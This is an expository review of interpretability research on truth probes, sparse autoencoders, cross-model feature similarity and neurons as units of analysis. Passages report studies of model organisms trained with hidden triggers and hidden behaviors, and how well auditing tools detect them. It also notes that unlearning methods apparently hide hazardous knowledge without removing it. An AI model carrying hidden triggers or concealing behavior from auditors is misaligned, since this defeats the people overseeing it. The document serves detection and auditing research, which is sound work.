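A truth probe's score for a sentence should depend partly on context. If a picture shows four children playing in water, the statement "the children are wet" becomes more likely to be true. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that truth probes respond to such information, but often also to unrelated sentences. When they moved the context sentence's activation along the truth direction, the score of the sentence after it changed. This suggests that the model uses the direction when it draws conclusions from context.

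Context can also rotate the truth direction without reversing it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the angle between the truth directions with and without context in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two directions were almost perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle layers, and on some datasets they moved apart again in later layers. A frozen probe should therefore transfer best in the middle layers. Text that contradicted what the model already knew rotated the direction more than text that agreed with it.

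Training a probe on several turns may also help. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate probe for agreement at each turn of a discussion. Directions from neighbouring turns were the most alike, and they became more alike as the discussion went on. The researchers therefore used a single probe trained on all turns.

### Representations that form in context

A long enough context can rearrange familiar words in a model's activation space. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of the words visited on a random walk between neighbours. After enough steps, the words' average activations formed a similar grid. The researchers tracked this change using the Dirichlet energy, which is the sum of the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words.

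For example, suppose "apple", "car" and "bird" are neighbours in a row and their activations are the single numbers 0, 5 and 1. The energy is 5² + 4² = 41. If the activations become 0, 1 and 2, the energy falls to 1² + 1² = 2. In the experiments, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model rapidly got better at predicting the next word.

The old arrangement can survive alongside the new one. Days of the week already form a ring in the model's activations. When Park and colleagues put the days in a different order, the original ring still lay in the two directions of greatest variation, and the new ring appeared in the next two. A probe that reads the original ring might therefore keep working.

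Researchers disagree about whether the model works out the grid at all. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that the correct predictions come from copying by induction heads, since any word that followed "apple" earlier is a valid next step. Disabling these heads made the predictions substantially worse. Simple averaging could also produce the geometry. If each word in the example takes the mean of its own activation and its neighbours', the values become 2.5, 2 and 3, and the energy falls from 41 to 1.25. Tests with mixtures of two graphs suggest that copying is only part of the explanation.

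*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that even when the new arrangement forms, models often can't use it flexibly for other purposes. In some cases the arrangement forms early and then deteriorates as the context grows.

### Autoencoders that ignore time

Researchers usually give an SAE element one label and apply that label at every token. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this assumes the element keeps its meaning throughout a text, although they didn't test SAEs. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) traces a related problem to how SAEs are trained. An ordinary SAE's loss is a sum of separate terms, one per token, so shuffling the tokens' activations leaves it unchanged. If a passage is about wizards for 100 tokens, the loss includes the sparsity penalty for "wizard" 100 times, just as it would if the 100 tokens came from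 unrelated texts. Statistically, using this loss is equivalent to assuming that the codes at different tokens are independent.

Real activations don't fit this assumption. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. They also found that describing the activations took more dimensions later in the text, while a TopK SAE allows the same number of active elements at every token. They prove that when too few elements are allowed, the SAE has to use different ones for nearly identical activations.

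Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into two parts:

h_t ≈ D(p_t + n_t).

D is the dictionary, p_t is the part of the code that an attention layer can predict from earlier tokens, and n_t is the code for what is new. Only n_t has to be sparse. On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as the best ordinary SAEs. The predictable code's similarity to the slowly changing part of the activations was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary SAEs. The predictable code also grouped the tokens of a story by event and separated the user's words from the assistant's in chats.

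Some of this smoothness is built in, because the predictable code is a weighted average of earlier tokens. Averaging may also help it recover Park and colleagues' grid, which ordinary SAEs recovered only in part. An intervention on the grid task is stronger evidence. Replacing a word's predictable code with another word's changed the model's predictions as expected for four of nine words, and no other code had this effect. The limits Lubana and colleagues list include the assumption that the new part is independent over time and the predictable part's smaller role in a late layer of Llama. They also didn't test whether either code keeps its meaning when a conversation reverses a factuality probe.

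*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a more conventional SAE but reserves some elements of its code for high-level features, and trains these to have similar values on neighbouring tokens and different values across texts. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) criticises both methods for fixing in advance which part of the code should change slowly, and instead learns from the data how long each feature tends to last.

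## Do separately trained networks share features, and are neurons a steadier unit?

Two networks trained separately on the same data usually develop similar abilities, but they may store a feature in different neurons or along different directions. Interpretability tools can also give very different results on networks that behave alike. In one set of small language models, a tool identified a behavior 41% of the time when researchers had trained it into the models, but only 16% of the time when the models had learned it from another model's answers. Studying a network's own neurons removes the randomness that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds, but not the differences between networks.

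### Same outputs, different insides

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If you swap two neurons, along with the weights going into and out of each, the network computes the same function. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The random starting weights largely determine what each neuron learns to do, so neuron 7 in one network has no special relation to neuron 7 in another.

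In a transformer's residual stream, even the axes are arbitrary. The network's components read from and write to the stream through weight matrices, so you can rotate all the activations and adjust every matrix to match without changing the output (the normalisation steps need small adjustments too). The feature for "dog" could therefore lie along (1, 0) in one network and (0.6, 0.8) in another.

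Neurons can't be freely rotated in this way, because a nonlinearity such as ReLU acts on each number separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45° first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). If the neurons of two networks computed the same things, they would differ only in order and scale, and researchers could match them one to one. This is a good theoretical reason to prefer neurons to directions in the residual stream.

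Networks can also solve the same task in different ways. For example, networks trained on modular addition can learn different frequencies, and no reordering or rotation turns one of these solutions into another.

### Measuring similarity

A common measure of similarity that ignores order and rotation is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Give both networks the same n inputs and subtract each network's mean activation. Then compute the dot product of every pair of activations, which gives an n × n table for each network, K and L. CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

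CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

Rotating a network's activations doesn't change their dot products, so it doesn't change the score. A more local measure counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

CKA can be high by chance. If two networks of width N produce independent random noise on n inputs, their score is about N/(n + N). With 1,000 inputs, such networks score about 0.5 at width 1,000 and about 0.8 at width 4,000. Unless there are far more inputs than neurons, wider networks score higher even if they have nothing in common.

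### Retrained language models

Pretraining is expensive, so most language models are trained only once. In 2025, van der Wal and colleagues released PolyPythias, which retrains five small Pythia models (14 to 410 million parameters) with nine new seeds each. The seed determined both the starting weights and the order of the data. Apart from a few outliers, benchmark performance and the linguistic information that probes could read developed similarly across runs. But a probe fitted separately to each run only tests whether the information is present, so similar results don't mean that the runs encode it in the same direction.

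Runs can differ much more when a model is barely large enough to learn a skill. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers with many seeds and found that performance near this threshold fell into two clusters. If 30% of runs learned a skill and scored 95% while the rest scored 5%, the average would be 32%, which is far from any run's score. A feature found in one successful run may be missing from most other runs of the same size, even with the same amount of data.

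Some researchers think these differences shrink as models improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that large networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. They found that better language models matched vision models more closely in which inputs they represented as similar. But the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether that counts as a strong match.

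The most damaging criticism is that much of the apparent convergence between networks comes from how similarity is measured. In 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected similarity scores by comparing them with the scores obtained after shuffling which inputs belonged together. The convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared, but the agreement about nearest neighbours remained. This agreement is limited, since two networks can have the same neighbours without sharing any directions. It is consistent with the earlier finding that probes can often be transferred between models if they read angles to example prompts.

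*Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic's summary of its 2023 SAE research, describes features as "largely universal between different models". That research studied small one-layer transformers, so it is weak evidence about large transformers.

### One behavior, seven training methods

A model organism is a language model that researchers have trained to show some behavior so they can check whether a tool finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result depends on the training method. They used two base models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and three harmless behaviors: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

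They trained the models on example conversations, on documents that incorporated the behavior, or on pairs of better and worse answers (known as DPO). They ran each kind of training once on its own and once mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. All six of these methods came after the model's normal training had finished. The seventh, meant to be more realistic, added the behavior to the data from OLMo's own DPO stage and repeated that stage.

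A stronger behavior is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until the models showed each behavior about equally often. On prompts that should trigger a behavior, nearly all the models showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. On other prompts, the behavior appeared in an average of 0.14% of answers. The researchers also trained 96 "students" on answers from these models or from models that had been told to show the behavior. Each student started from the other base model, so it could not inherit its teacher's weights.

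The main tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle received activations from prompts unrelated to the behavior. An investigator model that had not been told the behavior then had to identify it from the oracle's answers.

| How the model got the behavior | Behavior correctly named |
|---|---|
| Any of the seven methods, average | 41.1% |
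| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Student of a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a model given DPO afterwards | 6.0% |
| Student of an integrated DPO model | 4.8% |

Students of trained models averaged 16.3%. Szablewski and colleagues also tried steering and two methods that translate activations into likely words. The integrated models were usually among the hardest to interpret, but the ranking of the other methods changed with the behavior, the tool and the base model. They left SAEs out of the main comparison because SAEs gave so little usable signal.

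Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons with the oracle, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. For the submarine behavior, models trained on synthetic data were harder to interpret. Changing the order of the data made almost no difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake facts, which the tools rarely found anyway.

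These results measure what the tools recover, so they don't prove that the models represent the behaviors differently. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that training on narrow, unnatural text leaves traces of its style, which a student doesn't pick up from its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers. If so, the tools have partly been detecting the training data instead of the behavior. The models are small and the behaviors harmless, so the percentages may not apply to deception in a large model. But the results are good evidence that a tool's success on one model organism is a poor predictor of its success on another that behaves the same way.

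The strongest results also required the original model for comparison, which outside auditors often don't have.

### The case for neurons

Unlike an SAE's dictionary elements, neurons are already part of the network, so no one has to train a second model to find them.

Researchers stopped using neurons as their main unit of analysis because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

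Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire helped develop that explanation and now rejects it. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main job and gradually add related ones. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the things it detects an arbitrary mixture.

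Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Its best-known numbers come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the numbers depend on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job.

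The essay also reports that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons, according to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026). That seems to conflict with the study of Claude 3 Sonnet described earlier, in which SAE elements had almost nothing in common with their best-matching neurons. Some of the difference may come from which activations the SAEs read, since the Claude SAEs read the residual stream, where the outputs of many neurons add up.

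### What the measurements show

A transformer's neurons are in its MLP blocks, which alternate with attention. A neuron with activation a adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed list of weights called its output vector. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the November companion to Cammarata's essay, studied these neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons, called experts.

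Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also traced which other neurons drove each neuron and which used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. A judge model given the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because knowing the topic is often enough. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This reversed 73% of the reversible damage from removing the neuron. I give this result more weight than the 95% detection accuracy, because descriptions of SAE elements in random transformers also scored well at detection.

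The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended it to 23 models, measuring how many neurons a model must keep on each token if its loss may rise by 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models therefore need a smaller share of their neurons, but explaining a single token would mean reading more of them. In Goodfire's model, one expert is active on every token, and the original test left that expert untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18% under the same rule.

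inneratom-ai also found that the router can make neurons look more selective than they are, because it has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with a standard clustering method had almost the same effect. None of this refutes the 90% figure, which is about what neurons mean and not how many are needed.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to what activates a neuron and too little to what it adds to the output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or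 less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

### Legible on which text?

A neuron's description depends on the text researchers use to write and test it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises this objection to Goodfire's work. People want interpretability most for situations nobody has anticipated, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations. The post suggests testing neurons on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, rare tokens that cause strange behavior, system prompts, and prompts designed to bypass safeguards.

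Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. A neuron, unlike an SAE, is the same for every researcher, but researchers using different text can still label it differently.

### Neurons after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning doesn't reorder neurons, so researchers can compare each neuron before and after it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) made this comparison in models trained to have hidden triggers, to misbehave broadly after narrow training, or to absorb traits from another model's outputs. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during pretraining. The comparison also helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors.

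This is compatible with the finding that fine-tuning often breaks frozen probes. Suppose two neurons have output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a harmful request activates them at strengths 3 and 1. Together they add (3, 1) to the residual stream. If fine-tuning changes the strengths to 1 and 3, they add (1, 3) instead. The neurons' output vectors haven't changed, but their sum, which a probe reads, has rotated by 53°.

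The auditing results come from fine-tuned models whose originals were available for comparison. Hidden behaviors may be harder to find in models trained another way, a problem that *The Model Organism Lottery* describes.

Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally beat keyword and similarity search at detecting harmful text, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also studied models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so the features behind that knowledge can survive even when a model stops showing it.

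### Matching neurons across networks

Studying neurons directly avoids the randomness of training an interpretability tool, but the neurons still depend on the network's own random seed. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons of five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds, using 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same inputs. Two SAEs trained on the same network usually share a much larger fraction of their elements, but this is an easier test because the network stays the same.

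GPT-2 is an old design, and the share could be higher in newer models if Cammarata is right that better architectures have made neurons more legible. But the essay also gives a reason to expect mismatches between networks of different sizes. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found broadly legible neurons at every size. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car, so the small version's car neuron has no single counterpart in the larger one.
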